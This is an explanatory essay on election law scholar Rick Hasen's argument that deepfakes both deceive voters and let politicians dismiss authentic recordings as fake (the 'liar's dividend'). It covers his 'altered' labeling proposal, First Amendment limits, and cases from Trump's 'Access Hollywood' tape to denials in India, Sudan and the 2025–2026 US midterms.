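# Rick Hasen on the liar's dividend and trust in authentic political recordings

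## Cheap speech, shared facts and trust in election results

Rick Hasen, an election law scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that deepfakes harm elections in two ways. They can deceive voters about what a candidate said or did, and they let politicians dismiss real recordings as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

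A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. In an interview with the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement (2022), Hasen gave the examples of a politician in a sexually compromised position and a politician uttering a racial epithet. An authentic recording is audio, video or a photograph of something that really happened, with nothing of substance altered.

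Hasen worked on election disputes before he turned to deepfakes. Before joining the UCLA law faculty, he was Chancellor's Professor of Law and Political Science at the University of California, Irvine, and co-directed its Fair Elections and Free Speech Center. He was a CNN analyst during the 2020 campaign and writes the Election Law Blog. His warnings about deepfakes are part of a larger argument he has made since 2017 about what happens to elections when publishing costs almost nothing and voters no longer agree on whom to believe.

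### Cheap speech

The phrase "cheap speech" comes from Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar who was a year behind Hasen at UCLA's law school and took election law with him in about 1990. In *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do*, Volokh (1995) complained that the media of the day favored the rich and anyone whose work had mass appeal, because publishers invested only where they expected to earn back their costs and distributors had little shelf space. He expected computer networks to remove much of that cost and shift control from intermediaries (record labels, station owners, publishers) to speakers, who would no longer have to satisfy an editor first, and to listeners, who could choose their own mix of music and news.

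Volokh's forecast was hopeful, but he had reservations. In a passage he reprinted thirty years later on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025), he granted that being able to publish to the whole world doesn't make the world listen. Readers might use their new control to avoid opinions they disliked. Once news was tailored to each reader, people might also lose some of the "shared base of information" that the mass media had given them. Readers of a Democratic Party publication and readers of a Libertarian one could have trouble even talking to each other about the issues. Still, Volokh thought it "hardly likely" that American society would fall apart over this.

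Hasen starts from that reservation and makes it his main subject. He answered Volokh directly in *Cheap Speech and What It Has Done (To American Democracy)* (2017), an article written for a North Carolina law conference and finalized in 2018. On Election Law Blog, Hasen credited Volokh with foreseeing streaming music and video, tablets for reading books and the end of newspaper classified advertising. But in another post there, he wrote that what cheap speech had done to American democracy was "considerably darker than Volokh's vision". He later developed the article into a book, *Cheap Speech* (2022), which according to its subtitle is about how disinformation "poisons our politics" and how to cure it.

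By then Hasen was using "cheap speech" to mean both speech that costs little to produce and spread, which was Volokh's sense, and speech that is shoddy. In a New York Times opinion article, *How to Keep the Rising Tide of Fake News*, he wrote that Volokh had not foreseen an environment that favors speech of little value over the speech that voters most need.

The economics of local newspapers links the two senses. The technology that lowered the price of all speech also took away the income behind local reporting, an especially useful kind. Classified and other advertising used to pay for much of that reporting, but the business went to Craigslist, then to Facebook Marketplace and other sites, and advertisers no longer needed the local paper. Investigative reporting remained as expensive as ever, while a website that looks just like a local newspaper's and mixes lies with real stories costs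 very little to put up.

In *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices*, Hasen (2020) took figures on the damage to journalism from press reports. American journalism shrank by 23% between 2008 and 2017, and by 65% over about two decades. Between January and May of 2019, news organizations laid off roughly 3,000 journalists or offered them buyouts. These figures are old, and they measure jobs rather than what voters know. But they show that the decline was large and well under way before anyone could make a convincing deepfake on a phone.

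Hasen says that political parties, like newspapers, used to do some filtering. In a talk that the University of Virginia's law school hosted online (UVA Law, 2022), he said that thirty years earlier a politician like Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Georgia Republican, would have had to moderate her positions to win over the party's leaders. In 2022 she could ask supporters on social media for five dollars each, and the more inflammatory the appeal, the more money it was likely to raise.

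Volokh has moved partway towards this diagnosis. In *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us*, a reply to scholars who had discussed the book, Hasen (2022) reports Volokh's view that the book "identifies a tremendously serious problem". They still disagree about remedies. Hasen thinks a state has no more right to tell Twitter which politicians to carry than to tell The New York Times, while Volokh has tentatively endorsed treating such a platform more like a telephone company. Hasen wants an "altered" label on manipulated media, better disclosure of who pays for political messages, and a narrow ban on lies about when, where and how people vote, but he does not want the government to police political lies in general.

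### The post-truth era

Hasen calls the resulting condition the "post-truth era", by which he means a time when members of the public disagree fundamentally about basic facts and have no generally accepted arbiter to whom a broad range of people would turn to settle the matter. He does not mean that objective truth has ceased to exist. For deepfakes, the lack of an arbiter matters more than the disagreement, because people have always disagreed about facts, but settling a dispute over a recording requires someone whose judgment both sides will accept.

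The surveys Hasen cites in the 2020 essay document the disagreement well. In 2018 about three-quarters of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that human activity was the main cause of global warming, against 26% of Republicans. In a March 2019 poll, 83% of Democrats believed the Russian government had tried to influence the 2016 election, while 54% of Republicans believed it had not. The climate data also cast doubt on the idea that better information would close such gaps. Among Democrats, 93% of those who knew a lot about science blamed human activity, compared with 49% of those who knew little, but scientific knowledge made no difference among Republicans.

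Hasen does not give a full account of the causes, but he names two and calls their coincidence unlucky. One is polarization, as each of the two major parties has become more uniform and further from the other. The other is the decline of the trusted intermediaries, above all the news media, that used to help people separate truth from fiction. He also thinks that social media and polarization make each other worse, relying on an experiment by Michael Thaler in which people gave too much credit to news that flattered their party and overestimated their ability to tell true from false. A footnote cites a contrary finding by Katherine Clayton and colleagues that people tend to believe false information they encounter, whichever side it comes from. The general picture is therefore well supported, but the evidence for this particular mechanism is mixed.

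### Why elections depend on it

Political scientists' models assume that voters can find reliable shortcuts, such as a party label or a newspaper they trust, and use them to vote much as they would if they had studied policy. Hasen thinks the post-truth era undermines that assumption.

Two cases from the interview with the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement show how a voter's shortcut can fail. In 2016, Russian government employees posed online as Black activists and urged Black voters to sit out the presidential election. In Alabama's 2017 special Senate election, supporters of the Democrat, Doug Jones, posed without his knowledge as teetotal Baptists who backed his opponent, Roy Moore, and wanted to ban alcohol in the state. They did this to discourage moderate Republicans from voting. Voters in both cases relied on the sensible rule of considering who is speaking,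 but the speakers had faked their identities, which did not require a deepfake.

Elections also depend on the losing side accepting, even if unhappily, that the count was fair and trying to win the next one. Political scientists call this "losers' consent." Hasen argues that without it, officials struggle to govern people who deny their right to office, and voters who believe the other side stole the last election may tolerate their own side stealing the next one.

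In the October 2019 lecture at Saint Louis University that became the 2020 essay, Hasen asked whether voters on the losing side of a close election would trust the totals officials announced when they were hearing conspiracy theories about voting machines and foreign adversaries were attacking voting systems to weaken their confidence.

In the UVA Law talk, Hasen said that Donald Trump tweeted more than 400 times between election day, November 3, 2020, and November 21 to question the result or call it rigged. In December, Trump called supporters to a "wild" protest in Washington. Some of them found one another and organized in Facebook groups, and on January 6, 2021, a crowd attacked the Capitol while Congress was meeting to certify Joe Biden's victory. Hasen already had a draft of *Cheap Speech* that warned of election violence, and he had to rewrite it after the attack.

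At the start of the published book, and again in the talk, Hasen says that if the country had today's polarized politics but the technology of the 1950s, the January 6 attack would probably not have happened and confidence in elections would not have fallen as it did. This is a counterfactual judgement that can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun 2020 with 1950s technology. Nor does it rest on a comparison of places or periods that would separate the effect of technology from everything else that has changed since the 1950s.

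The mechanism behind it is plausible enough. An editor or a producer would have stood between Trump and most of his audience, and a supporter in one state would have had no cheap way to find thousands of others. But the thought experiment holds polarization fixed while it takes the technology away, and Hasen himself believes that social media make polarization worse. If he is right about that, the two do not come apart so neatly. (This probably helps his case, since it gives technology a larger share of the blame.)

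A more damaging objection comes from the law professor Guy Charles, whom Hasen quotes at length in his reply to the book's critics. Charles thinks the main problem is demand for misinformation, not its supply. Many voters, perhaps the larger group, are, he says, "not in the market for truthful political information"; they filter what they hear through their party loyalty or look for whatever fits what they already believe. Such voters might well have found someone to tell them that Trump had won even without Twitter. Hasen does not refute this. He answers that if Charles is right, the problem is much harder, and reformers should concentrate on the people in the middle who are still open to persuasion. It seems safe to conclude that cheap speech made the attack easier to organize, but it is much less certain that there would have been no attack without it.

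To show how far losers' consent had broken down, Hasen told the same UVA Law audience about a March 2021 survey in which only 26% of Republican voters believed that Biden had won "fair and square". He added, in April 2022, that not much had changed. The survey was taken two months after the attack on the Capitol, and newer polls are a better guide to how far Americans trust their elections today.

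### Altered ballot-counting footage in California

Hasen's account of 2020 involves tweets and Facebook groups, but not AI. In 2026, the registrar of Los Angeles County, who runs the county's elections, reported that someone had used AI during California's June primary to manipulate publicly available footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, briefly mention the episode, citing Politico's newsletter Digital Future Daily of July 13, 2026. They do not say who altered the footage or how many people saw it, so the case shows that such fakes exist, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Powers Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry less about a fake candidate advertisement than about fake evidence for whatever conspiracy theory is popular on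 election night.

The case is apt because it involves footage of a vote count. WNYC's *California's attorney general refutes Trump's baseless claim of election fraud* reported that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, answered claims of a rigged count by pointing out that anyone could watch Los Angeles County's count on a livestream. Officials put such footage online so that doubters can check the count for themselves, but it also gives forgers material to work with.

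Other fakes from that primary were cruder. Tuquero (2026), in *Image of a blue-haired person does not show ‘California voter’ committing fraud*, traced a widely shared picture of someone stuffing a ballot box to Google's image generator. The generator's logo was still in the corner of the picture, and the lettering on the box was warped and misspelled.

Much of the misinformation did not require AI. One popular claim was that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late-night update. McCullough (2026), in *No, Spencer Pratt didn’t get zero votes*, found that some candidates' totals had updated shortly before Pratt's because of a lag in the Associated Press's automated data. Another post alleged that officials had rejected the ballots of tens of thousands of Pratt's supporters over their signatures. It included a photograph of a notice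 that the registrar sends to voters whose signature is missing or does not match. Tat reported in *County elections officials deploy a tool in the midterms to dispel misinformation* (2026) that the registrar's office replied that it had challenged about 9,700 ballots for mismatched signatures and nearly 3,000 for missing ones, and had told all of those voters how to fix the problem. Five people in the office watch for such posts and reply when they think it can make a difference.

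## The argument that fake recordings devalue real ones

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) surveyed the harms that convincing fakes might cause, from pornography with a celebrity's face in it to invented war crimes. Almost all the harms they list occur because somebody believes a fake. The liar's dividend, by contrast, is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling real, damaging evidence fake, which works because the audience knows that fakes exist.

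Someone accused of misconduct could also make an altered video that contradicts the accusation, but Chesney and Citron think this is risky, since an expert may expose it. Denouncing the authentic recording as a deepfake is much easier, because the liar doesn't need technical skill or evidence.

Chesney and Citron expect denials of real recordings to become more credible as the public learns about deepfakes. The liar's dividend grows, they write, "in proportion to success in educating the public". Learning that anyone can fake a video makes people warier of all video without helping them pick out the fakes. They add that many Americans already distrusted the news, and that people tend to reject information they dislike. The possibility of a deepfake gives people a respectable excuse to reject a recording they would rather not believe.

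In 2019 this argument was a forecast. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) have since reported some experimental support for it in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that, as AI-generated ads spread during the 2026 midterm campaign, experts feared voters would start to doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes.

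### From doubt to denial

In the 2020 essay, Hasen draws on a political scientist and an economist to arrive at the liar's dividend. The political scientist, Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College, argued in 2018 that the main danger of misinformation on social media is that people will discount all information because any of it might be false. Nyhan was writing about ordinary fake news, in *Why Fears of Fake News Are Overhyped*. Hasen extends the point to deepfakes and expects the discounting to get worse as they improve.

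Hasen also thinks young people will doubt real recordings more than older people will. His evidence is a 2018 Gallup poll in which 33% of adults under 30 trusted the media, compared with 53% of those 65 and older. The poll is rather weak support, since a person can distrust a television network and still believe a video.

The more common fake recordings are, the less sure a viewer can be that any given recording is real, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 politicians made a certain offensive remark, and that authentic tapes of 100 of them surface. If fakes surface for 0.5% of the 800 who didn't make the remark, there are four fake tapes, and a viewer who sees a tape can be 96% sure that the politician made the remark (100 out of 104). If fakes surface for 10% of the 800, there are 80 fake tapes, and the viewer can be only 56% sure (100 out of 180).

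In general, if f is the share of innocent politicians with a fake tape,

chance that the remark is real = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × f)

The probability drops to 50% when f reaches 12.5%. The authentic tapes haven't changed, and a viewer who hesitates when the probability is 56% is reasoning correctly.

But viewers have to guess f. If the true rate is 0.5% and a public awareness campaign leaves people thinking it is 10%, they will be 56% sure when they should be 96% sure. This is one way Chesney and Citron could be right about education. It also suggests that a campaign could do less damage by telling people how common fakes are, not just that they exist.

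The economist George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, described the used-car trade in his 1970 paper on the "market for lemons". A seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so buyers offer less for every car to cover the risk. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which leaves a larger share of lemons on the market, and buyers lower their offers again. Hasen expects the same to happen to reputable news organizations once plausible fakes flood the market, with people paying less for all information and bad information crowding out good.

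In a second illustration, also with invented numbers, a true report costs 6 to produce and is worth 10 to a reader. A fake costs almost nothing to make and is worth 0. Readers who can't tell them apart will pay 10 multiplied by the share of reports that are true. When 80% are true, readers pay 8 and an honest reporter earns 2. At 60%, they pay 6 and the reporter breaks even. Below 60%, honest reporters lose money, and each one who quits lowers the share of true reports, and therefore the price, further. Forgers can continue at almost any price. Readers lose too, because they would have paid 6 for a report worth 10 if they could have recognized it.

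The tape illustration is about how far a viewer should trust an existing recording, while the market illustration is about whether anyone will keep paying to produce true reports.

I think most economists would say the supply argument is the weaker of the two, because readers do not draw on a common pool of anonymous reports.

Readers pay for a newspaper whose name they know, and they would leave if it printed fakes. The lemons model fits an unsourced clip in a social media feed much better. Local papers were losing their advertising income well before deepfakes arrived, so their decline is not evidence of a lemons spiral. Hasen granted in a footnote that dealers such as CarMax and cheap online information have partly solved the problem for used cars, but he saw no comparable market solution for misinformation.

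In the last step, a politician caught on tape claims that the recording is a deepfake. The chance that this is true is 1 in 26 when fakes are rare, but rises to 4 in 9 when fakes surface for 10% of innocent politicians. Hasen doubts that many people believed Donald Trump's private suggestion that the "Access Hollywood" tape was fake, but he expects future candidates in that position to be believed more often. By 2022 he could cite a newer case, Roger Stone's dismissal of documentary footage. This step depends only on doubt about recordings, so the liar's dividend could exist even if the market for news were perfectly healthy.

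### Voters who want lemons

Buyers in Akerlof's model want a good car, but Charles (2022), in *Giving People What They Want*, doubts that voters want good political information. If Republicans and Democrats each want stories that flatter their side, and get them, then the market "is working perfectly" and there is no market failure to correct. Charles adds that this is no way to run a democracy. But if the problem is demand, remedies that act only on supply will not solve it.

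Ilya Somin, a law professor who blogs at The Volokh Conspiracy, explains where the demand for misinformation comes from in Reason's *The Demand for Political Misinformation is a Bigger Danger than the Supply*. When he sold an old car, he and the buyer took it to an independent mechanic, and the buyer had every reason to listen because a mistake would have cost money. By contrast, a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who believes something false suffers almost no consequences and can behave like a sports fan. Somin also points out that the lies behind fascism and communism spread without Facebook or Twitter.

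Hasen anticipated the difficulty in *Cheap Speech*, where he wrote that it is as if part of the car market "actually demands lemons while rejecting reliable cars". In his reply to Charles, he partly concedes the point by appealing to the persuadable middle. He puts his hope in a coalition of the left and the center-right committed to the rule of law, but admits that polarization makes one harder to build than ever. Persuadable voters still give his reforms a purpose, but he does not estimate how many there are, and the value of the reforms depends heavily on that number.

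The objection seriously weakens the market for lemons as a description of politics. It weakens the idea of the liar's dividend less, because a false denial is the kind of falsehood that a politician's supporters might want. Charles and Somin could answer that such supporters would have found some other excuse without deepfakes, which is probably true of the most committed ones.

Yet fakes can also change the minds of supporters who are trying to be accurate. In the tape illustration, suppose a supporter initially saw only a 2% chance that the politician would say such a thing. If fakes are rare, the tape should raise that to 67%. If fakes surface for 10% of innocent politicians, it should raise it only to 9%. An opponent who began at 60% would go to 99% in the first case and 88% in the second. So two honest viewers who would once have broadly agreed about a tape may now reach opposite conclusions.

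Recent elections give Charles and Somin some support. In the elections of 2023 and 2024, politicians' willingness to lie overshadowed the effect of AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*. But calling an authentic recording fake is also a politician's lie, so a count of influential deepfakes would miss it.

### Institutions as the backstop

Some philosophers doubt that recordings ever earned trust on their own. Rini (2019) gave the debate its vocabulary in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* by describing recordings as a "backstop" for ordinary testimony. Rini argued that people are more careful with the truth when a recording might contradict them, so if recordings lose their authority, testimony may become less reliable too. Habgood-Coote (2023) replied in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that deepfakes are much less alarming once one recognizes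 the social norms that govern how people make and use recordings, and also pointed to the long history of doctored photographs.

Gavin Wilde, who worked on election security at the US National Security Council, makes a similar argument in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025). He agrees that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but he looks to institutions rather than digital tools for better safeguards. If he is right, Hasen's prediction that "we will no longer be able to trust what we see and hear" is too sweeping, because people can still trust a recording based on who vouches for it.

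In the tape illustration, an institution could restore readers' confidence. Suppose fakes surface for 10% of innocent politicians, but a newspaper checks every tape before publication, catching 95% of the fakes and publishing all the authentic ones. It then publishes only four of the 80 fakes alongside the 100 authentic tapes, so a reader can again be 96% sure that a published tape is authentic.

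Hasen already agrees with much of this. He defines the post-truth era by the lack of an accepted arbiter, which is a point about institutions. In the talk hosted by UVA Law, he called for subsidies for local investigative journalism and praised bar associations for going after lawyers who had lied about the 2020 election. He also proposed a voluntary seal of approval for news outlets that follow standards such as looking for two sources and giving the subject of a story a chance to respond. The seal would do for a news story roughly what Somin's mechanic did for the car. Hasen and Wilde differ over priorities, since in 2020 Hasen called labeling, which depends on detection technology, the "top way to deal with the deep fake problem".

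Relying on institutions has its own difficulties. Chesney and Citron expected newsrooms to hold back real, disturbing footage for fear that it was fake, and expected opponents to plant fakes to embarrass them. A newspaper's check reassures only the people who trust the newspaper. A certificate of authenticity is worthless "if citizens distrust the certifier", according to Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever*, and the institutions that might certify recordings are growing weaker.

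### Hasen's "altered" label

Hasen wants a law requiring social media platforms and other websites with many users to label altered video and audio as "altered", using the best reasonably available technology. In *Cheap Speech* he limited the proposal to recordings of political candidates and elected officials. Ordinary cropping and color correction would not count as alteration. Platforms would not have to judge anyone's motive, so satire would get the same label as a malicious fake. People could still post both.

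He prefers this to letting the government decide which political claims are true. An agency under a president who calls unwelcome reporting "fake news" could declare true stories false, and then, he writes, "the cure would be worse than the disease". The Supreme Court showed similar fears in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. Hasen reads the opinions, including the dissent, as showing that all nine justices were deeply skeptical of penalties for false speech in political campaigns. He would still let an agency publish its own view of the facts, which voters could accept or reject.

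Hasen thinks that whether a recording has been altered is a more objective question, since one can compare it with the original. This works well when an original exists. Chesney and Citron describe a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up a shooting target. Someone replaced the target with the US Constitution, and journalists could debunk the fake quickly because the real picture was already circulating widely. But a video generated entirely by AI has no original to compare it with.

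The label is supposed to protect authentic recordings indirectly. Hasen expects viewers to become more confident in unlabeled recordings. How confident they should be depends on the detector. In the tape illustration, with 100 authentic tapes and 80 fakes, a detector that labels 90% of the fakes leaves eight unlabeled, and an unlabeled tape is 93% likely to be real. A detector that labels half the fakes leaves 40 unlabeled, and the likelihood falls to 71%. Labeling authentic tapes as fake is worse for the politician's accusers, because a lying politician can then cite the platform's label. If the better detector also wrongly labels five authentic tapes, the labeled group contains those five and 72 fakes, and a viewer who trusts the label will give each authentic tape in it about a 6% chance of being real.

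Hasen admitted in 2020 that detection technology could not yet catch the most sophisticated fakes. The tools voters have at hand are still unreliable. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves. A platform using specialized detectors might do better. Marking a file when it is created doesn't fully solve the problem either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found that watermarks and metadata often disappear as content moves between platforms, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

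Even with a good detector, a politician could still deny an authentic recording by claiming that the detector had missed a fake. Franks (2022) criticizes labels more broadly in *Who Pays for Cheap Speech?*. She notes that Hasen himself is unsure whether labels help people judge information, and she doubts that they make anyone want accurate information. Labels might therefore help the persuadable voters Hasen has in mind, if detection is accurate, but they offer little protection against a denial aimed at loyal supporters.

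### Labels in court

A labeling law makes a company say something, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to ban it. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected California's requirement that certain anti-abortion pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. But it did not rule out requiring businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Hasen argues that the label "altered" qualifies because it can be verified and the platforms are commercial enterprises. He chose it over "manipulated", the word in a 2019 California law, because courts may object to the government attaching an insulting label to political speech.

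Compulsory labels are in some tension with Hasen's view that platforms, like newspapers, make editorial decisions that the state must leave alone. The more a platform resembles The New York Times, the harder it is to treat a compulsory label as a routine consumer notice. Hasen seems to have become less confident that the government can require labels. In 2020 he thought it "likely has the power" to do so, but in the 2022 talk he warned that the requirement could conflict with the compelled-speech doctrine.

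Even so, 31 states had election deepfake laws by 2026, and Powers Gardner and Cleland expected some to fail in court. They object that a narrow definition of AI lets forgers evade the law by switching tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. Most of the state laws only require people to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Courts have treated outright bans harshly. For example, a federal judge struck down California's 2024 ban under the First Amendment. Disclosure laws in most states had not yet been challenged when R Street Institute previewed the 2026 campaign in *AI and Elections*. Their survival would only partly support Hasen's case, because requiring an ad's maker to disclose AI is easier to defend than requiring a platform to inspect and label what other people post.

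Hasen's argument about deepfakes dates from 2020 to 2022, and there is no clear sign that he has changed it. His Safeguarding Democracy Project at UCLA has continued to work on election threats, including through a September 2025 webinar on the risk of federal interference in the midterms. He also moderated the webinar *Media, Social Media, and the Changing Election Information Environment in 2026*, which electionline listed with Citron and Nyhan as speakers.

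## Politicians who called real recordings fake

In his 2020 essay, Hasen's example of a politician disowning a real recording was the "Access Hollywood" tape, which did not involve AI. In October 2016, a month before the presidential election, The Washington Post published the 2005 video, in which a live microphone caught Donald Trump bragging to Billy Bush, then a host of the show, about kissing and groping women. Trump apologized a day later: "I said it, I was wrong, and I apologize."

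In November 2017, The New York Times reported that Trump had told a senator and an adviser the *Access Hollywood* tape was not authentic, and had talked of hiring someone to find out whether the voice was his. According to CBS News' *Why are we talking about the Access Hollywood tape again?*, he had told the senator as early as January that "we don't think that was my voice". ABC News confirmed the report, and Klein (2017) noted in *In questioning authenticity of 'Access Hollywood' tape, President Trump seeks to define own reality* that nobody had offered evidence for the theory.

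The evidence that the recording was real was overwhelming. Trump had already admitted to the words, and Bush, who was there, said that of course the voice was Trump's, as WHYY's *Billy Bush* reported. Arianne Zucker, an actress who appears in the video, also called it authentic. The show's host told viewers, "He said every one of those words," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017).

Trump's denial seems to have achieved nothing. Hasen doubts its effect because "people know what they saw and heard", and he notes that Trump apparently never made it in public. Even Trump's press secretary, Sarah Sanders, would not defend it and said only that voters had settled the matter by electing him. The denial also cannot explain how Trump survived the scandal, because he is only known to have questioned the tape after he won the election. Hasen suggests that WikiLeaks may have helped Trump by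 starting to publish the stolen emails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman less than an hour after the tape came out.

Hasen's second example is closer to what he had predicted. In March 2022, The Washington Post described more than 20 hours of footage of Roger Stone, a Republican operative, shot for the documentary *A Storm Foretold*. According to the Post's article as it ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), the footage shows Stone privately coordinating protests after the 2020 election and, in January 2021, exchanging text messages with leaders of far-right groups involved in the attack on the Capitol. In the UVA Law talk a few weeks later, Hasen said Stone had responded by calling the videos deepfakes, and that the liar's dividend had now appeared "in the wild".

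The case that the footage is real rests on who shot it. The Danish director Christoffer Guldbrandsen followed Stone for years with what Truthdig's *Like a Raging Stone* calls "astonishing access", and a forger would have had to invent many hours of consistent material. Stone's denial did not stop the Post from publishing or Guldbrandsen from releasing the film. It is unknown how many of Stone's admirers believed the denial.

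Stone also used more ordinary denials. He told The Hill that he had not known about or condoned anything illegal at the Capitol, and that the Post's article was "rife with inaccuracies" (*New evidence details Roger Stone's efforts against 2020 election*). He had already declined to answer any question in a 90-minute deposition before the House committee investigating the attack. Falsely calling a recording fake carries little risk in a press statement but can lead to prosecution if done under oath.

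### Leaked audio in India and Sudan

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, the Tamil Nadu leader of India's ruling party, the BJP, released two recordings of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. The first is a noisy 26-second clip in which a voice accuses members of Thiagarajan's own party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. The second is 56 seconds long and much clearer, and in it the voice disparages the DMK and praises the BJP. Thiagarajan called the first clip "machine-generated" and said that technical analysis "clearly shows it is not authentic", The Hindu reported. He blamed the second on a "blackmail gang" that was fabricating audio, according to The South First's *'Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,' says PTR; deems new audio a 'deepfake'* (2023).

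The two clips attributed to Thiagarajan were tested more carefully than the recordings in the other cases. For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), the nonprofit Witness arranged three independent analyses, two by the detection companies DeepMedia and Reality Defender and one by researchers at the University of Naples Federico II, who compared both clips with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches. All three judged the second clip authentic, and DeepMedia's software gave that result a confidence of 87%. DeepMedia could not reach a conclusion about the first clip, while Reality Defender called it "very likely fake". The Naples team found that its opening matched Thiagarajan's voice but the rest drifted away from it, perhaps because of the noise.

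Only Thiagarajan's denial of the second clip was demonstrably false. If Reality Defender was right about the first clip, his denial of that one was true, which would have made his false denial of the second easier to believe.

Despite his denial, the state's chief minister moved him from finance to information technology about two weeks after the clips came out, Deccan Herald reported. The clips may not have been the only reason, since ministers and party officials also resented his tight control of the state's money, according to Deccan Chronicle. He stayed in the cabinet, but there is no way to tell whether the denial helped.

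In April 2023, war broke out in Sudan between the army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* describes a leaked recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol, talking with political associates, mocks the army's leader and seems ready to accept any offer from the RSF. That July, Ardol posted a "joint public statement" on Twitter saying that his enemies had made the recording with AI from samples of his voice online. "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even those who are deceased," he wrote.

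Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, concludes that the recording was authentic, citing the African Arguments article and public investigations. The article does not mention a forensic test, so the evidence is weaker than for Thiagarajan's second clip.

Mohamed's study is unusual in examining how people responded to the denial. Mohamed collected the most-liked written replies to Ardol's post, removed those with profanity, and labeled the remaining 105 in three rounds. Replies that accepted Ardol's story counted as "trusting" and those that rejected it as "distrusting". Mohamed labeled 91.4% distrusting and only 1.9% (two replies) trusting. For comparison, Mohamed did the same with 106 replies to a March 2024 post containing a deepfake in which Sudan's army chief appears to order attacks on civilians, and labeled 82.1% distrusting and 9.4% trusting. Fewer of these commenters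 believed the false denial than believed the fake recording.

The replies also suggest why Ardol failed. Disbelief that AI had made the recording was the most common theme, at 35.2% of those Mohamed identified. Some people pointed out that it had three speakers, overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet produce. Others called for accountability ("If you say something, be able to stand by it") or said that Ardol's reputation spoke for itself. A few told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

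These replies are a poor guide to Sudanese opinion. People who comment on political posts tend to be more partisan than people who only read them, and ranking replies by likes favors views the crowd already holds. Dropping the profane replies probably removed some of Ardol's angriest critics. The main reason people gave for disbelieving him also depends on the technology of 2023, when voice cloning handled Sudanese dialects badly. As it improves, listeners will have less reason to say that a messy, colloquial phone call must be real. Ardol's failure is therefore compatible with Hasen's expectation that later politicians will have more success than Trump did.

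### Blaming AI in 2025 and 2026

On September 2, 2025, a reporter asked Trump about a viral video of someone throwing a bag and a long white object out of an upstairs window at the White House. *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so* (Kellman, 2025) quotes his reply: "No, that's probably AI." He argued that the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each. But hours earlier, his press team had told news outlets that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance while the president was away. Newsday (2025) reported that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent and that the flags moved naturally.

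Little was at stake, although Smith (2025) noted that rumors about Trump's health had been circulating and that this was his first public appearance in nearly a week. He may have been wrong about the windows. The case is better known for what he said next: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The remark may have been a joke, but it accurately describes the liar's dividend. Trump made it in front of reporters, whereas eight years earlier he had apparently kept his doubts about the "Access Hollywood" tape private.

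On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said that a video Trump had posted of an American strike on a boat was very likely made with AI, and described its "almost cartoonish animation". Trump said the strike had killed 11 people. Reuters ran the video through a manipulation detector and found no sign of tampering, but was still checking it at the time of its report, according to a copy kept by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war.

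Ñáñez's government then abandoned his position. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, said on state television that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and called it murder, as reported in Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. By the end of November, the National Assembly was setting up a commission to investigate the strikes, according to Reuters' *Venezuela's National Assembly to investigate US boat strikes* (2025). The denial had become a problem because Venezuela could hardly accuse the United States of a killing while insisting that the video of it was fake.

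Most of the disputes that reached the news in the 2026 midterms were about fakes. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, told her Republican opponent to stop posting AI videos of her saying things she had never said. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes ads featuring defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which studies how to authenticate digital records, told The American Prospect that people had also dismissed real footage as fake, including videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers in Minneapolis days before a fatal encounter with them. Rose didn't attribute the claim to a politician.

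One of the midterm ads, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, was an AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading aloud old social media posts that he had really written. A candidate in that position can truthfully call the video fake, but doing so could lead some viewers to conclude that the posts were fake too.

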